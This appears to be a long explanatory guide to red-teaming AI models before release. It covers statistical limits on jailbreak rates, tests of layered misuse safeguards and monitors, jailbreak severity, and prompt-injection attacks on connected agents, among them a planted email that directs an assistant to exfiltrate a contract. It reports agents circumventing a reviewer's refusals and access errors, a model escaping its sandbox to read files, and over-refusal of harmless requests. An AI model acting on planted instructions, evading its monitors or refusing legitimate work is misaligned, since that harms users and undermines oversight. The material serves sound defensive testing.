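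The limit that testing puts on the success rate for a topic or model version depends on the hours spent on that topic or version. If a 1,000-hour campaign covers four topics equally, each gets 250 hours, and finding no successful attacks on pathogens limits the rate only to at most one success per 83 hours. Similarly, suppose testers spend 800 hours on early checkpoints, find several jailbreaks that the developer fixes, and then spend 200 hours on the release version without finding any. The first 800 hours were useful because they led to fixes, but only the last 200 count towards the limit for the release version, which is one success per 67 hours, or up to 150 successes among the 10,000 people.

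The result also depends on what counts as a success. The four firms that attacked Astra found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria. Those criteria are a sensible way to find the most dangerous attacks, but the result doesn't rule out jailbreaks that unlock only a little or that make the model noticeably worse at the task.

All of this arithmetic depends on a constant rate, and real attackers don't have one.

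People differ enormously in skill. In an extreme case, a few people can break the safeguards within an hour and everyone else never will. A team of 45 testers who work 22 hours each puts in about 1,000 hours, but in this case it counts only as a sample of 45 people. If none of them succeeds, up to 6.4% of attackers could still have the necessary skill, or about 640 in 10,000, compared with 30 under the simple calculation. Adding testers, especially ones with different backgrounds, would lower this number, but extra hours from the same 45 people would not.

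Testers' skill can also make the bound too pessimistic. Developers choose testers who are better at red-teaming than the public, and often give them grey-box access that real attackers lack. A thousand hours of their work may be worth far more than a thousand hours from curious users. It is less clear that it is worth more than a thousand hours from a determined criminal group, which is the comparison that matters for catastrophic risks.

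Testing hours provide less evidence when testers use the same methods. If ten testers all work through the same published list of techniques, they mostly repeat each other's work. In the worst case, their 1,000 hours provide only as much evidence as 100, and the bound rises from one success per 333 hours to one per 33. Hiring several firms doesn't solve this if they all learned from the same papers and contests.

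New attack techniques change the rate after testing ends. OpenAI built a fixed set of jailbreak prompts for Astra using attacker models instructed to break earlier GPT models. As OpenAI expected, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused fewer of these prompts than Astra did. The comparison puts the older models at a disadvantage, but it illustrates how safeguards that hold against current attacks may fail against later ones. A report of a clean result should therefore include the test date.

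Except for the skill and access of selected testers, these complications mostly make a clean result weaker evidence than 3/T suggests. The formula is therefore more useful for rejecting a claim than for supporting one. If a developer relies on 200 clean hours, readers can object that the result is consistent with as many as one success per 67 hours, even without knowing how the testers worked.

### Dividing a fixed budget

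Under the formula, another 100 hours of testing halves the upper bound for a topic that has already had 100 hours, but lowers it by only about 9% for a topic that has had 1,000. So a developer shouldn't give all its hours to the most serious topic, even if that topic is far more serious than the others.

If the developer assigns each topic a weight for severity, it can divide the testing hours so as to minimise the sum of each weight multiplied by that topic's bound, 3/T. The sum is smallest when hours are proportional to the square root of the weights, so a topic nine times as serious as another gets three times the hours. The weights are guesses, and the rule assumes that all topics are equally hard to test, so it works best as a check on a plan made on other grounds. If a plan gives biology 50 times as many hours as bias, the developer should be able to explain why.

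How testing is split between people and automated attackers depends mainly on whether a program can check whether an attack succeeded. In cybersecurity it often can, because an exploit either works on the target or doesn't. A program can also check whether a prompt injection made the agent send money or delete a file. In biology, someone with laboratory experience usually has to read the answer and judge whether it would help. Automated attackers can elicit thousands of answers, but the experts' reading time soon limits how many can be assessed.

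Astra's results give some support for spending heavily on automation in cyber. OpenAI's own searches for new techniques found additional jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, while the four outside firms found none that met OpenAI's criteria. The comparison is uneven because OpenAI's red-teamers often had privileged access to the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. It is also unclear whether the jailbreaks OpenAI found would have met the criteria it set for the firms. Still, a developer that relied only on the firms would have missed these jailbreaks.

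People are still better than automated tools at noticing problems that nobody defined in advance. Ahmad and colleagues point out that human testers' findings can then inform automated tests. This suggests an order in which testers explore first, automated attackers produce variations on what they find, and the testers return to the attacks that nearly succeeded.

Retests need their own share of the testing budget from the start. Otherwise the first round will use up most of it, since there is always another promising lead to follow, and little will be left for testing the release version. Automated tools can rerun old attacks with little effort. Human testers are more useful for trying to get around a fix, because a developer may have blocked little more than the exact attack in the report.

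The following allocation is illustrative and assumes a $500,000 budget, $200 per tester-hour including support, and $2 per GPU-hour. The four named topics have severity weights of 9, 9, 4 and 1, and their hours are in proportion to the square roots of those weights, 3:3:2:1.

| Use | Tester-hours | GPU-hours | Upper bound if testers find nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | 450 | 10,000 | One success per 150 hours |
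| Cyber misuse | 450 | 15,000 | One per 150 hours |
| Connected tools and prompt injection | 300 | 10,000 | One per 100 hours |
| Bias and less-used languages | 150 | 2,500 | One per 50 hours |
| Open-ended testing | 150 | 0 | Not applicable |
| Reading flagged automated results | 100 | 0 | Not applicable |
| Retests on the release version | 400 | 12,500 | One per 133 hours, all topics together |
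| **Total** | **2,000** | **50,000** | |

Of the money, $400,000 goes to people and $100,000 to computing power. The 100 hours of reading are enough for 1,200 flagged results at five minutes each. A developer with its own chips and few qualified testers could reasonably rely more on automation, but it would then need more reading hours.

Fourteen people working full time could finish everything except the retests in 15 working days, and ten could do the retests in another five. The campaign would therefore take 20 working days of testing, plus the time the developer needs for repairs before the retests. Finishing in three working days would take 84 people and leave no time to fix anything before the retests.

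The shares of testing hours should change as results come in. If two testers independently find the same weakness in the first week, a third is unlikely to learn much by looking for it again, so those hours can go to another topic. If the first round finds almost nothing, the developer should spend the hours set aside for retests on new attacks against the release version, rather than cut them to save money. Preferably, the testers making these attacks should have taken no part in the first round.

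## Testing the safeguards against misuse

A safeguard test measures how much harmful help a determined person can still get from the finished product. An attack that gets past one layer of protection often fails at the next, so testers need to know which layers are in place.

### The layers around GPT-6 Astra

Astra's first layer is its training to refuse. On the fixed set of jailbreak prompts, with the other layers off, Astra refused 98.2% of the prompts in the most severe biology category and 91.5% of those about cyber. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10.3% and 59.0%, respectively. For half of the prompts, OpenAI used an attacker model that had not contributed to Astra's training data. Even if all the cyber failures were in that half, Astra would still have refused 83% of the cyber prompts there, so its resistance can't come only from familiarity with one attacker.

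Another test uses attackers that hold a conversation and change tactics after each reply. The model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any attempt, so passing gets harder as the number of attempts grows. For accounts it considers high-risk, OpenAI also turns on a setting that makes Astra refuse most dual-use cyber work, meaning work that could help either attackers or defenders.

An activation classifier checks the model's internal activity for patterns while the model writes an answer. If a pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user until a separate check has cleared or blocked the answer. OpenAI uses these classifiers only for higher-risk cases and has to tune them for each model, because the patterns differ. A topic classifier has the simpler task of identifying whether a message concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity.

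Anything a classifier flags goes to the safety reasoner, a monitoring model that compares the answer with a list of threat types and blocks high-risk answers. With GPT-5.6, the classifiers and the reasoner together caught 94.8% of the biology examples and 80.6% of the cyber examples in a test set that OpenAI made difficult on purpose.

The remaining layers depend on who the user is. Accounts that reach a certain level of risk get a deeper automated review and sometimes a human one. OpenAI can then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, or suspend or ban it. Trusted-access programmes give vetted users help that others can't get. The one for cybersecurity offers a more permissive configuration called Daybreak Blue, and a separate programme serves life-science organisations. Neither removes monitoring or allows the most dangerous kinds of help.

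| Layer | Question for the tester | What a short campaign can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Does the model help if the request comes in disguise, or in pieces over a long conversation? | A great deal |
| Activation classifiers | Do they still react when harmful content looks harmless on the surface? | A good deal, if testers can see which layer blocked them |
| Topic classifiers | Can a prohibited request pass as a different subject? | A good deal, with the same visibility |
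| Safety reasoner | Can misleading context make a prohibited answer look like a permitted one? | A good deal, with the same visibility |
| Account enforcement | How much help does a persistent misuser get before losing access? | Very little |
| Trusted access | Who can get the permissive version, and what does it still refuse? | Mostly the second part |

Testing each layer separately doesn't show how well the layers work together. If 10% of attacks get past the refusals and 20% get past the monitors, only 2% get past both, provided the two fail independently. If every attack that gets past the refusals also gets past the monitors, the figure is 10%. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to make shared weaknesses less likely, but only an attack on all the layers together can show whether this worked.

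### Why bans are hard to test

Account enforcement responds to a pattern of behaviour, and a three-day campaign is barely long enough for a pattern to form. Testers also can't do their job if the developer keeps banning them. The outside firms that attacked Astra used a special testing interface, so their results are weak evidence of how quickly the developer would have banned an ordinary account for the same behaviour.

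This is a significant gap because OpenAI's case for its biology safeguards relies partly on bans wearing down an attacker who needs help many times. If a banned user can open another account and continue the same afternoon, bans hinder the attacker much less than that case requires.

A longer exercise could measure how well OpenAI enforces its rules against accounts that misuse Astra. Testers would open a few dozen ordinary paid accounts and follow a scripted pattern of misuse on each for several weeks, without the enforcement staff knowing which accounts were theirs. They would count the harmful answers each account received before OpenAI acted and check how easily a banned tester could return. OpenAI publishes no such figures for Astra.

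Businesses that build their own products on Astra complicate enforcement further. They can label requests to show OpenAI which customer sent each one, but labelling is optional. Without labels, OpenAI may have to either tolerate one customer's misuse or restrict everyone who uses the product. Testers should therefore try at least one such product as well as OpenAI's own.

Trusted access is harder to test than refusals. A red-teamer with access to Daybreak Blue can easily check what it refuses, but testing whether a criminal could pass the identity check or take over a member's account requires specialists in fraud and account security, and the agreement of anyone whose account they target.

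### The test procedure

The developer and testers first fix a set of prohibited requests, each with a rubric that defines harmful help. If they set these after the attacks have begun, they may be tempted to count any odd answer as a success or dismiss a real one. For GPT-5.5's biology campaigns, OpenAI supplied some of the requests and rubrics, and outside experts wrote other rubrics. Outside contributions are valuable because a developer's own list can test only the limits the developer has already thought of.

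A set can also consist of whole tasks. While preparing for the Critical level in biology, OpenAI created six tasks based on its scenarios for new biological threats. Red-teamers tried to complete them, and GPT-5.6's safeguards caught 93.5% of the key prompts they used. This format tests whether safeguards can detect a dangerous project from the questions people ask while working on it. Those questions may differ considerably from the ones a policy team would write.

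The testers then need a baseline without safeguards. SecureBio ran its main tests of Sol with OpenAI's biological filters switched off and also used a helpful-only version. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a task in which an agent must get genetic sequences past the screening tools of DNA synthesis companies. The helpful-only version usually got past one commercial tool, though by a known method that would be inconvenient in practice. The launch candidate refused the task outright, so its refusal was blocking something the model could otherwise do.

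After this, the testers attack the full stack and record which layer stopped each attempt. They should use an ordinary account, a high-risk account and a trusted one, because Astra's protections differ between them. In GPT-5.5's biology campaigns, experts who kept trying got prohibited answers from the model itself, but the safety reasoner caught the serious ones. Recording only the final result would have hidden how much the protection depended on the reasoner.

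If an attack works, the testers try it on requests they did not use to develop it. A simple method is to give them half of the prohibited requests and hold back the other half. For GPT-5.6, an attack first had to produce prohibited answers to several requests. OpenAI then tried it on CyberGym and ExploitBench, two benchmarks in which a model works through long hacking tasks.

A jailbreak that nearly always gets a single answer can still be a poor tool for an extended attack. If a task takes 200 steps and the safeguards have a 1% chance of stopping each one, the attacker finishes only 0.99^200 of the time, or about 13%. This figure assumes that one block ends the task and that the chance of a block at each step is independent of the others. An attacker who can retry a blocked step will do better, as will one whose method evades the safeguards every time.

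Testers also need to repeat and vary attacks, including those that only partly worked. AISI and its US counterpart CAISI built automated systems for this while testing Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic reports that they refined a less effective jailbreak into an effective universal one. A developer that stops investigating weak jailbreaks may therefore miss some that attackers could strengthen.

Finally, the testers send harmless requests to the same version of the stack. They should repeat this check after every fix, because the easiest way to stop a jailbreak is to refuse everything that resembles it.

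### How OpenAI rates a jailbreak

To decide which jailbreaks to fix first, a developer needs to know how severe each one is. OpenAI's severity test for Astra first measures coverage gain, which is how much prohibited help the jailbreak opens up. If there is a gain, OpenAI then measures capability degradation, which is how much worse the model performs the task while jailbroken. Some jailbreaks need such strange or roundabout instructions that the model strays from the task.

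OpenAI screens cybersecurity jailbreaks on a small part of ExploitBench, then uses the full benchmark to measure lost ability. It doesn't describe an equivalent benchmark for biology, where experts would probably have to judge much of the output.

For example, testers might have 100 prohibited requests and 100 exploit-writing tasks. They would measure coverage with all safeguards on, and ability with blocking turned off so that the result reflects only the jailbreak's effect on the model.

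| | No jailbreak | Jailbreak A | Jailbreak B | Jailbreak C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited requests answered | 2 | 62 | 5 | 52 |
| Coverage gain | – | 60 | 3 | 50 |
| Exploit tasks solved | 80 | 20 | 79 | 76 |
| Share of ability kept | 100% | 25% | 99% | 95% |

Jailbreak C needs fixing first. It unlocks slightly fewer requests than A but preserves nearly all of the model's capability, whereas A makes a strong model perform like a weak one. B reduces capability by almost nothing but unlocks only three more requests.

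That ranking could be wrong about B. If one of B's three requests is the step that a catastrophic attack depends on, B may be more dangerous than C, and a plain count would not show this. The developer can reduce the problem by giving more weight to the most consequential requests. OpenAI's threat model includes narrow attacks that enable such a step, but the company doesn't explain how its coverage score treats them.

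A's rating also depends on what else the attacker could use. If the best freely downloadable model solves only 10 of the tasks, a jailbroken model that solves 20 is a real gain, even if the jailbreak removed 75% of its ability. As models improve, a jailbreak can remove a larger share of their ability and still leave them dangerous. The number of tasks the jailbroken model can still solve is therefore more informative than the percentage of ability lost.

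OpenAI published figures of this kind for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its automated search used over 700,000 GPU-hours and produced a universal jailbreak. With blocking off, Sol solved 83.0% of CyberGym tasks under this jailbreak. It solved 83.6% without the jailbreak, so the attack barely reduced its ability. With all the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks at first and on none after OpenAI added mitigations.

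The 10.0% and the 83.0% measure different things. The safeguards stopped most of the attack's runs, but a run that got through gave the attacker essentially all of Sol's skill. The final 0% applies only to this attack, and other testers kept breaking Sol's safeguards in other ways.

Developers don't yet share a measure of jailbreak severity, although Anthropic has started work on one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Until they agree on one, "no serious jailbreaks found" will mean something slightly different in each system card.

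### What testers found in Astra

OpenAI's own team used three approaches. It reran known jailbreaks, and those previously reported for cyber produced no successful exploits on ExploitBench. It then tried systematic variations of established attacks, which also produced no successful exploits. The third approach, an automated search for new techniques, found jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploit development. OpenAI added mitigations for these jailbreaks and was still testing the mitigations against new and adapted attacks when it published the card.

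The old methods and close variants of them had stopped working, but a search for unfamiliar methods still found some that worked. Astra would have had a perfect result if the campaign had included only regression tests.

The four private firms that attacked the safeguards used both human experts and automated tools. They had grey-box access, and OpenAI asked them to submit complete records so that it could reproduce their attacks. None found a jailbreak that met the severity criteria.

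This result looks better than the one for GPT-5.6, but the two exercises differ in ways that make the improvement hard to measure. Four private organisations tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month, and OpenAI had to fix what they found before launch. Those testers could read the safety reasoner's chain of thought, which would help anyone trying to mislead it. OpenAI mentions only that Astra's testers received feedback on blocking decisions. If they had less access, that may explain part of the clean result. OpenAI also describes different criteria for the two models, so an attack that counted against GPT-5.6 might not have counted against Astra.

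SecureBio tested whether the safeguards distinguish dangerous biology requests from harmless ones. Its BioTIER benchmark counts a request as refused if a filter blocks it or if a panel of AI models rates the answer as having no real substance.

| BioTIER result | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused requests that SecureBio wanted refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Answered harmless requests | 99% | 95.3% |

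Astra gave substantive answers to roughly one in six of the dangerous requests, about half as many as Sol did. But when SecureBio tested Sol, it reported that the best models refuse over 90%.

Astra answered many of these requests even though four firms had found no serious jailbreak. The most likely explanation is that the two tests use different rules. OpenAI's severity test counts only help that OpenAI's policy prohibits, whereas SecureBio decided for itself what the model should refuse. If the policy permits a request that SecureBio considers dangerous, a user can get an answer without a jailbreak. SecureBio also noted that Sol's unrefused answers varied a good deal in risk, so the answers in the remaining 17.1% are not all equally dangerous. Even so, a developer should have experts read those answers and decide whether the fault lies in the safeguards or in the policy.

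### AISI's record against earlier models

AISI's tests of Astra's predecessors are the best reason for caution about Astra's clean result. According to OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, AISI developed a universal cyber jailbreak of that model in six hours of expert red-teaming. The jailbreak also worked over many turns with the model acting as an agent.

Six hours is alarmingly little time, but an outside attacker would probably need longer, because AISI's staff are unusually skilled and did not have to worry about being banned partway through.

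OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't confirm that the final version worked because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5's launch configuration blocked every serious cyber jailbreak it had verified from its other outside campaigns. This is useful evidence about those attacks, but it doesn't replace a retest by the people who had broken the safeguards, because they would have known how to adapt their method.

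This failure should be easy to avoid. Before a retest, the developer can send the tester's version a few requests that each layer of safeguards should block and a few that every layer should allow. If the results differ from those on the launch version, something is misconfigured, and the developer can fix it before using up the tester's time. The developer also needs to schedule the retest early enough that one such mistake doesn't delay it past the launch date.

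AISI had extensive grey-box access when testing GPT-5.6, including the exact wording of the policy and the safety reasoner's chain of thought. AISI and OpenAI went through several rounds of attack and repair, and AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often developing them within hours. Some supported long tasks such as finding software flaws and writing exploits, apparently without making the model less capable. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate each reported jailbreak, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

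AISI's expectation deserves more weight than the successful repairs. If the same team breaks each new version within hours, the repairs are probably stopping individual attacks without removing the underlying weakness. A steady rise in the time needed to break each version would be better evidence that the safeguards are improving. Testers should therefore record the hours spent on every jailbreak, and developers should publish those figures.

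Private firms and AISI both tested GPT-5.6, and OpenAI reported that it had mitigated everything the firms found. Someone who read only that part of the system card would have had a much better impression of the safeguards than someone who read all of it. For Astra, OpenAI reports AISI's work on misaligned behaviour and on how easily monitors can follow the model's reasoning, but lists no AISI jailbreak test. The published evidence for Astra's safeguards against misuse therefore includes no result from the team with the strongest record of breaking such safeguards.

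Astra is probably much harder to jailbreak than Sol, since it refuses more often and old attacks failed against it. It is unknown whether AISI would now need days instead of hours to jailbreak it. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind, and it aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

Outside tests of Anthropic's models also don't establish how well Claude's safeguards hold up against a user who wants to cause harm. In its card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that an outside partner saw the related model Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox and read files outside its test environment. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. The incident concerns containment, and the 16-hour biology exercise with Mythos 5.2 measured capability, so neither is evidence about safeguards against misuse.

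### The cost to legitimate users

A model's refusal rate for harmful requests is hard to interpret without its rate for harmless ones, because a model that refused everything would pass every jailbreak test. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller relative of Astra, refused 87.5% of the cyber jailbreak prompts, compared with 79.8% for the more capable GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI cautions that some of Luna's higher robustness scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse more requests, including legitimate ones.

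Astra wrongly refuses harmless biology requests more often than Sol did. The share refused rose from 1.1% to 2.2% on OpenAI's own test, and from 1% to 4.7% on SecureBio's test of the full safeguards. OpenAI reports that Astra is better than its predecessors at refusing harmful requests and also at helping with legitimate ones, but these results contradict the second claim for biology.

A small increase in the refusal rate for harmless requests can affect many people because most users are harmless. If a million biology requests included a thousand dangerous ones, then at the BioTIER rates Astra would answer about 167 fewer dangerous requests than Sol but refuse about 37,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 220 for each additional dangerous request it stopped. Real requests differ from benchmark questions, so the true ratio could be very different. A ratio of 220 to 1 could still be worthwhile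 if the dangerous requests might contribute to a pandemic, but it would be hard to justify for minor harms.

The trade-off is sharper in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders do much of the same work. Security teams often need a proof-of-concept exploit, a small program that shows that a flaw is real, to decide what to repair first. In OpenAI's test of defensive work, Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks with its ordinary safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. On authorised red-teaming tasks, completion rose from 7.4% to 76.9%.

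Daybreak Blue leaves some limits in place. On another test, which covers arbitrary cyber requests, Astra fully completed 3.5% even with the permissive access. This suggests that a trusted-access programme can restore much defensive work without allowing everything else. But defenders who haven't joined get little of this help, and small organisations may find it harder to qualify than large companies do.

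OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) acknowledges that the launch safeguards would cause more friction than the company ultimately wants. They may interrupt long-running tasks and work that appears unrelated to security. Testers who send only security questions would miss these interruptions, so the harmless set should include ordinary programming and office tasks that run for hours.

Anthropic faced the same problem with Claude Fable 5. It classed penetration testing, exploit development and bug-bounty work as "high-risk dual use", while recognising that security professionals do this work every day. It expected to block these uses until it could better restrict access to people it could trust. The request alone often doesn't show whether the work is legitimate, because the same exploit may be legal or criminal depending on who authorised it.

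Outside experts can help define more precisely which requests the safeguards should allow. Advisers to OpenAI on GPT-5.5 recommended allowing many kinds of authorised vulnerability research when the target is the user's own system, open-source software or a laboratory set-up, and when the output serves defence, such as a patch or a way to detect an attack. A tester can turn this advice into matched pairs of requests that differ only in the target or the intended output. If the safeguards treat both requests in a pair the same way, they are responding to the subject rather than the risk.

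Some users will switch to a model with weaker safeguards. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that even the most cautious open-weight model refused fewer than half of the dangerous biology requests. SecureBio estimated that closed models were only about four months ahead in capability. This weakens the case for blocking help that an open model already gives, because blocking it hinders legitimate users while an attacker can go elsewhere. The case remains strong for help that only the newest models can give, so a developer could reserve its strictest refusals for that help and compare its prohibited set with the best open models before each campaign.

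## Testing connected tools, data sources and interfaces

Misuse tests treat the user as the attacker. Once a model can read email, open web pages and act in other software, the attacker may be someone else, and the user may be the victim. Testers then have to examine every channel through which the model reads outside data or acts. These connected interfaces include browsers, plugins, programming interfaces and connectors, which link the model to services such as a mailbox or a shared drive.

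### Why a connected product needs its own test

A language model receives the user's request and the contents of an email as one stream of text. It has to distinguish instructions from material it should only work on, so anyone who can put text in front of it can try to direct it. Anthropic points out that for a browser agent, this includes anyone who wrote the page or its embedded documents, advertisements or scripts.

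The harm a planted instruction can do depends on the rest of the product. A chatbot with no connections can only give a bad answer. An assistant that reads strangers' emails but can't send anything is fairly safe, and so is one that sends messages but reads only what its user typed. But an assistant that can do both and also open a drive full of contracts gives a stranger a way to steal them. Testing the model alone won't reveal this risk, because it comes from the combination of tools and data the assistant can use.

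A model's resistance to prompt injection can also vary widely between products. The AI security vendor SuperAlign quotes Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, no injection succeeded in 200 attempts, even without extra safeguards. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. Readers therefore need to know what a model was connected to before they can judge a claim that it "resists prompt injection".

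Some flaws are in ordinary software, such as the code that keeps a user logged in to a website, rather than in the model, so safety training cannot fix them.

### From an email to an unwanted action

Suppose an office worker asks an AI assistant to go through the morning's email and draft replies. The assistant can read the mailbox and a shared drive, open web pages and send messages. One email looks like a supplier's query, but further down it contains instructions for the assistant to find a contract on the drive and send its contents to an outside address.

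| Step | What could stop the attack here |
|---|---|
| The email arrives | A mail filter, or a setting that keeps unknown senders' mail away from the assistant |
| The connector passes the text to the model | A classifier that screens incoming content, or labels that mark it as outside data |
| The model reads the planted text | Training to treat such text as information and not as an order |
| The model looks for the contract | Access limited to the files this task needs |
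| The model prepares to send the contents | A monitor that compares the action with the user's request, or a rule against sending private data out |
| The product carries out the action | A request for confirmation that shows the user the recipient and the contents |
| The assistant reports that the replies are ready | A visible log of actions, an alert, or a way to recall the message |

A benchmark that tests only the model measures only the defence in the third row. The other defences belong to the product, and some of them work even when an attack on the model succeeds completely. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes one. After ChatGPT calls a connector, its browser can open only stored copies of web pages, so it can't leak private data through a live request to an attacker's site. These copies are less current than live pages, and OpenAI said it might change the rule as safety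 training improved. That would replace a fixed barrier with a tendency of the model, which is a poor trade unless the tendency is extremely reliable. The rule also doesn't stop data from leaking by other routes, such as outgoing email.

Confirmation requests prevent some failures better than others. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplace applications with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, then repeated the tests with a policy that told the model when to stop and ask the user. The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, and GPT-6 Astra's from 6.8% to 4.3%. But Astra's rate of data leaks stayed about the same (4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it). This is probably because a purchase is easy to recognise as needing approval, while a leak can be part of a message that looks routine.

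An agent that is blocked at one step may look for another route. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a second model reviews certain commands and can refuse them. OpenAI started test runs just after such a refusal. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by resubmitting a similar command, and in 0.3% it exploited gaps in the reviewer's configuration, while Astra never tried. When the agents instead met a warning from their environment, such as an access-denied error, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. The agents in these tests were trying to finish their own user's task, so it is unclear whether they would be as persistent on an attacker's behalf. Testers can find out by letting a run continue after a defence has blocked the first attempt.

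### The test procedure

The testers start by listing every input the assistant can read and every action it can take. Easily forgotten inputs include calendar invitations, file names, code comments, error messages and anything the assistant saved from earlier conversations. Some actions are also easy to forget, such as loading an image from an outside server, which sends that server a request that can carry data.

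A product with eight inputs and six actions has 48 input-action pairs, probably too many to test thoroughly. The testers rank them by who can write to the input, how much harm the action could do and whether anyone could undo it. A stranger's email paired with an outgoing payment ranks near the top. An internal wiki paired with a new calendar entry ranks lower, unless outside contractors can edit the wiki. Saved memory should also rank high because text the assistant reads may affect what it does days later, when nobody remembers the source.

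Next, the testers build a realistic setting and plant instructions in it. A mailbox with a single email looks like a test, so they add newsletters, long threads and invented colleagues. All the accounts, data and money should be fake, and the address that receives stolen data should belong to the testers. They can also put a unique marker in each confidential file, so that finding the marker somewhere it shouldn't be proves a leak.

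Testers should also vary the user's request. Planted text has much less opportunity to change what the model does when the user says "summarise these emails" than when they say "deal with my inbox", and real users will say both.

The testers fix the number of attempts per scenario in advance and let the attacker adjust the planted text after each failure. For every attempt, they record whether the model followed the text, whether it called the tool and whether the harmful action was completed. If an assistant tries to send the contract in 40% of runs and a network rule stops it every time, no data has leaked, but the product depends entirely on that rule.

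In a public contest run by Gray Swan, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) counted an attack as successful only if the agent completed the harmful action and concealed it from the user. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 attempts succeeded, or about 3.2%. Success rates for individual models ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. Concealment is worth measuring because a user who notices an attack can sometimes limit the damage. But telling the user about a payment after it is made does not recover the money, so a pre-release test should count completed actions and concealed ones separately.

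Automated attackers are very good at manipulating models with planted text. On an internal copy of the contest, OpenAI's attacker model GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. A campaign that relies only on people to write planted text will therefore probably miss many attacks that would work. However, the comparison covered only manipulation of the model, so it provides little evidence about whether people or automated attackers are better at finding flaws in the surrounding software.

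Finally, the testers run the same tasks with nothing planted, and again with harmless requests in the emails, such as a colleague asking what time a meeting starts. This lets them check that the assistant hasn't simply stopped acting on email.

### The connector assessment for GPT-5

OpenAI tested GPT-5 on an internal platform, through its API and inside ChatGPT. Two outside groups spent two weeks testing ChatGPT's connectors and the defences around them, looking for prompt-injection weaknesses across the whole system. They reported 47 findings, 10 of which were notable. OpenAI updated its safeguards and how it handled connectors before the release, and planned more work on other risks the groups had identified.

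So OpenAI released GPT-5 with some known problems unresolved. This wasn't necessarily wrong, since some may have been trivial, but OpenAI doesn't describe them. It also doesn't explain what made a finding notable, how many of the 10 notable ones it had fully fixed, or whether the other 37 were duplicates, minor issues or mistakes.

The assessment's tester-hours are also unknown. Even the 9,000-hour total for GPT-5's outside testing is in doubt, because the system card now online lists more than 5,000 hours, the figure OpenAI has elsewhere given for biology alone. If the lower total is right, testers averaged about 12 hours each, and it is hard to say how much time went to other topics.

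The two groups found ten notable problems with the connectors in a fortnight. In a separate test, Gray Swan ran a prompt-injection benchmark on the model by itself, and GPT-5's thinking model had the best result of any model so far. The assessment was worth doing because that result alone might have led someone to expect few problems with the connectors.

### CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) red-teamed ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer and browser for the user. Early access helped CAISI's team understand how the system was built, but the team attacked the released version. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the findings.

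CAISI found two previously unknown security vulnerabilities in OpenAI's agent. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have used them to take remote control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session, and to impersonate the user on other websites they had logged into. CAISI at first thought the product's other protections made the flaws impossible to exploit. It then got past those protections by combining the flaws with agent hijacking, in which planted content takes over what the agent does. The complete attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported it at once, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

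CAISI had expertise in both conventional security and language models. It may have needed the first to find the two flaws and the second to recognize that they were harmful. It also used ChatGPT Agent itself to help with the search. A developer that hires separate firms to test software and prompt injection should make sure the firms talk to each other.

The figures are OpenAI's own. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, confirms in *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) that CAISI found security issues in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems and that the companies made improvements as a result. It refers readers to the companies' posts, as does UK AISI, which took part in the wider work. Neither body would probably refer readers to an account it thought was wrong, but neither has published its own success rate or repair time.

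The repair was very fast, but customers were already using the product when CAISI attacked it, so the two flaws could have harmed someone before the fix. Early access long enough for the full attack might have exposed them before launch.

### Reading Gray Swan's figures for Astra

Gray Swan's 1,810 attacks on Astra covered coding, tool use and computer use, and aimed to steal or destroy data, compromise systems or make unauthorised payments.

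To convert the success rates within 15 attempts (8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol) into rates per attempt, suppose every attempt has the same chance p of working and no attempt affects another. The chance that k attempts all fail is then (1 − p)^k, and the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With k = 15:

- Astra: p = 1 − (1 − 0.085)^(1/15) ≈ 0.0059, or about 0.6%
- GPT-5.6 Sol: p = 1 − (1 − 0.270)^(1/15) ≈ 0.0208, or about 2.1%

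A success rate of 0.6% is still a risk because an attacker can target many people. If 10,000 people each had Astra process one such message, in situations like those in the benchmark, about 59 attacks would succeed.

The conversion is rough because OpenAI averaged the published figures over scenarios, and some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an attempt works 12% of the time in one scenario out of ten and never works in the other nine. Within 15 attempts, the attacker succeeds 85% of the time in the weak scenario, which gives the same average of 8.5% across all ten. But the average chance of success for a single attempt is 1.2%, twice what the formula gives. After 100 attempts, the average would reach only 10%, compared with about 45% if all the scenarios were equally difficult.

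The error is always in this direction as long as the attempts within each scenario are independent and equally likely to work. Attackers soon break the easy scenarios, and further attempts there add nothing to the average. The formula therefore understates the danger of the first attempt and overstates how much repeated attempts add.

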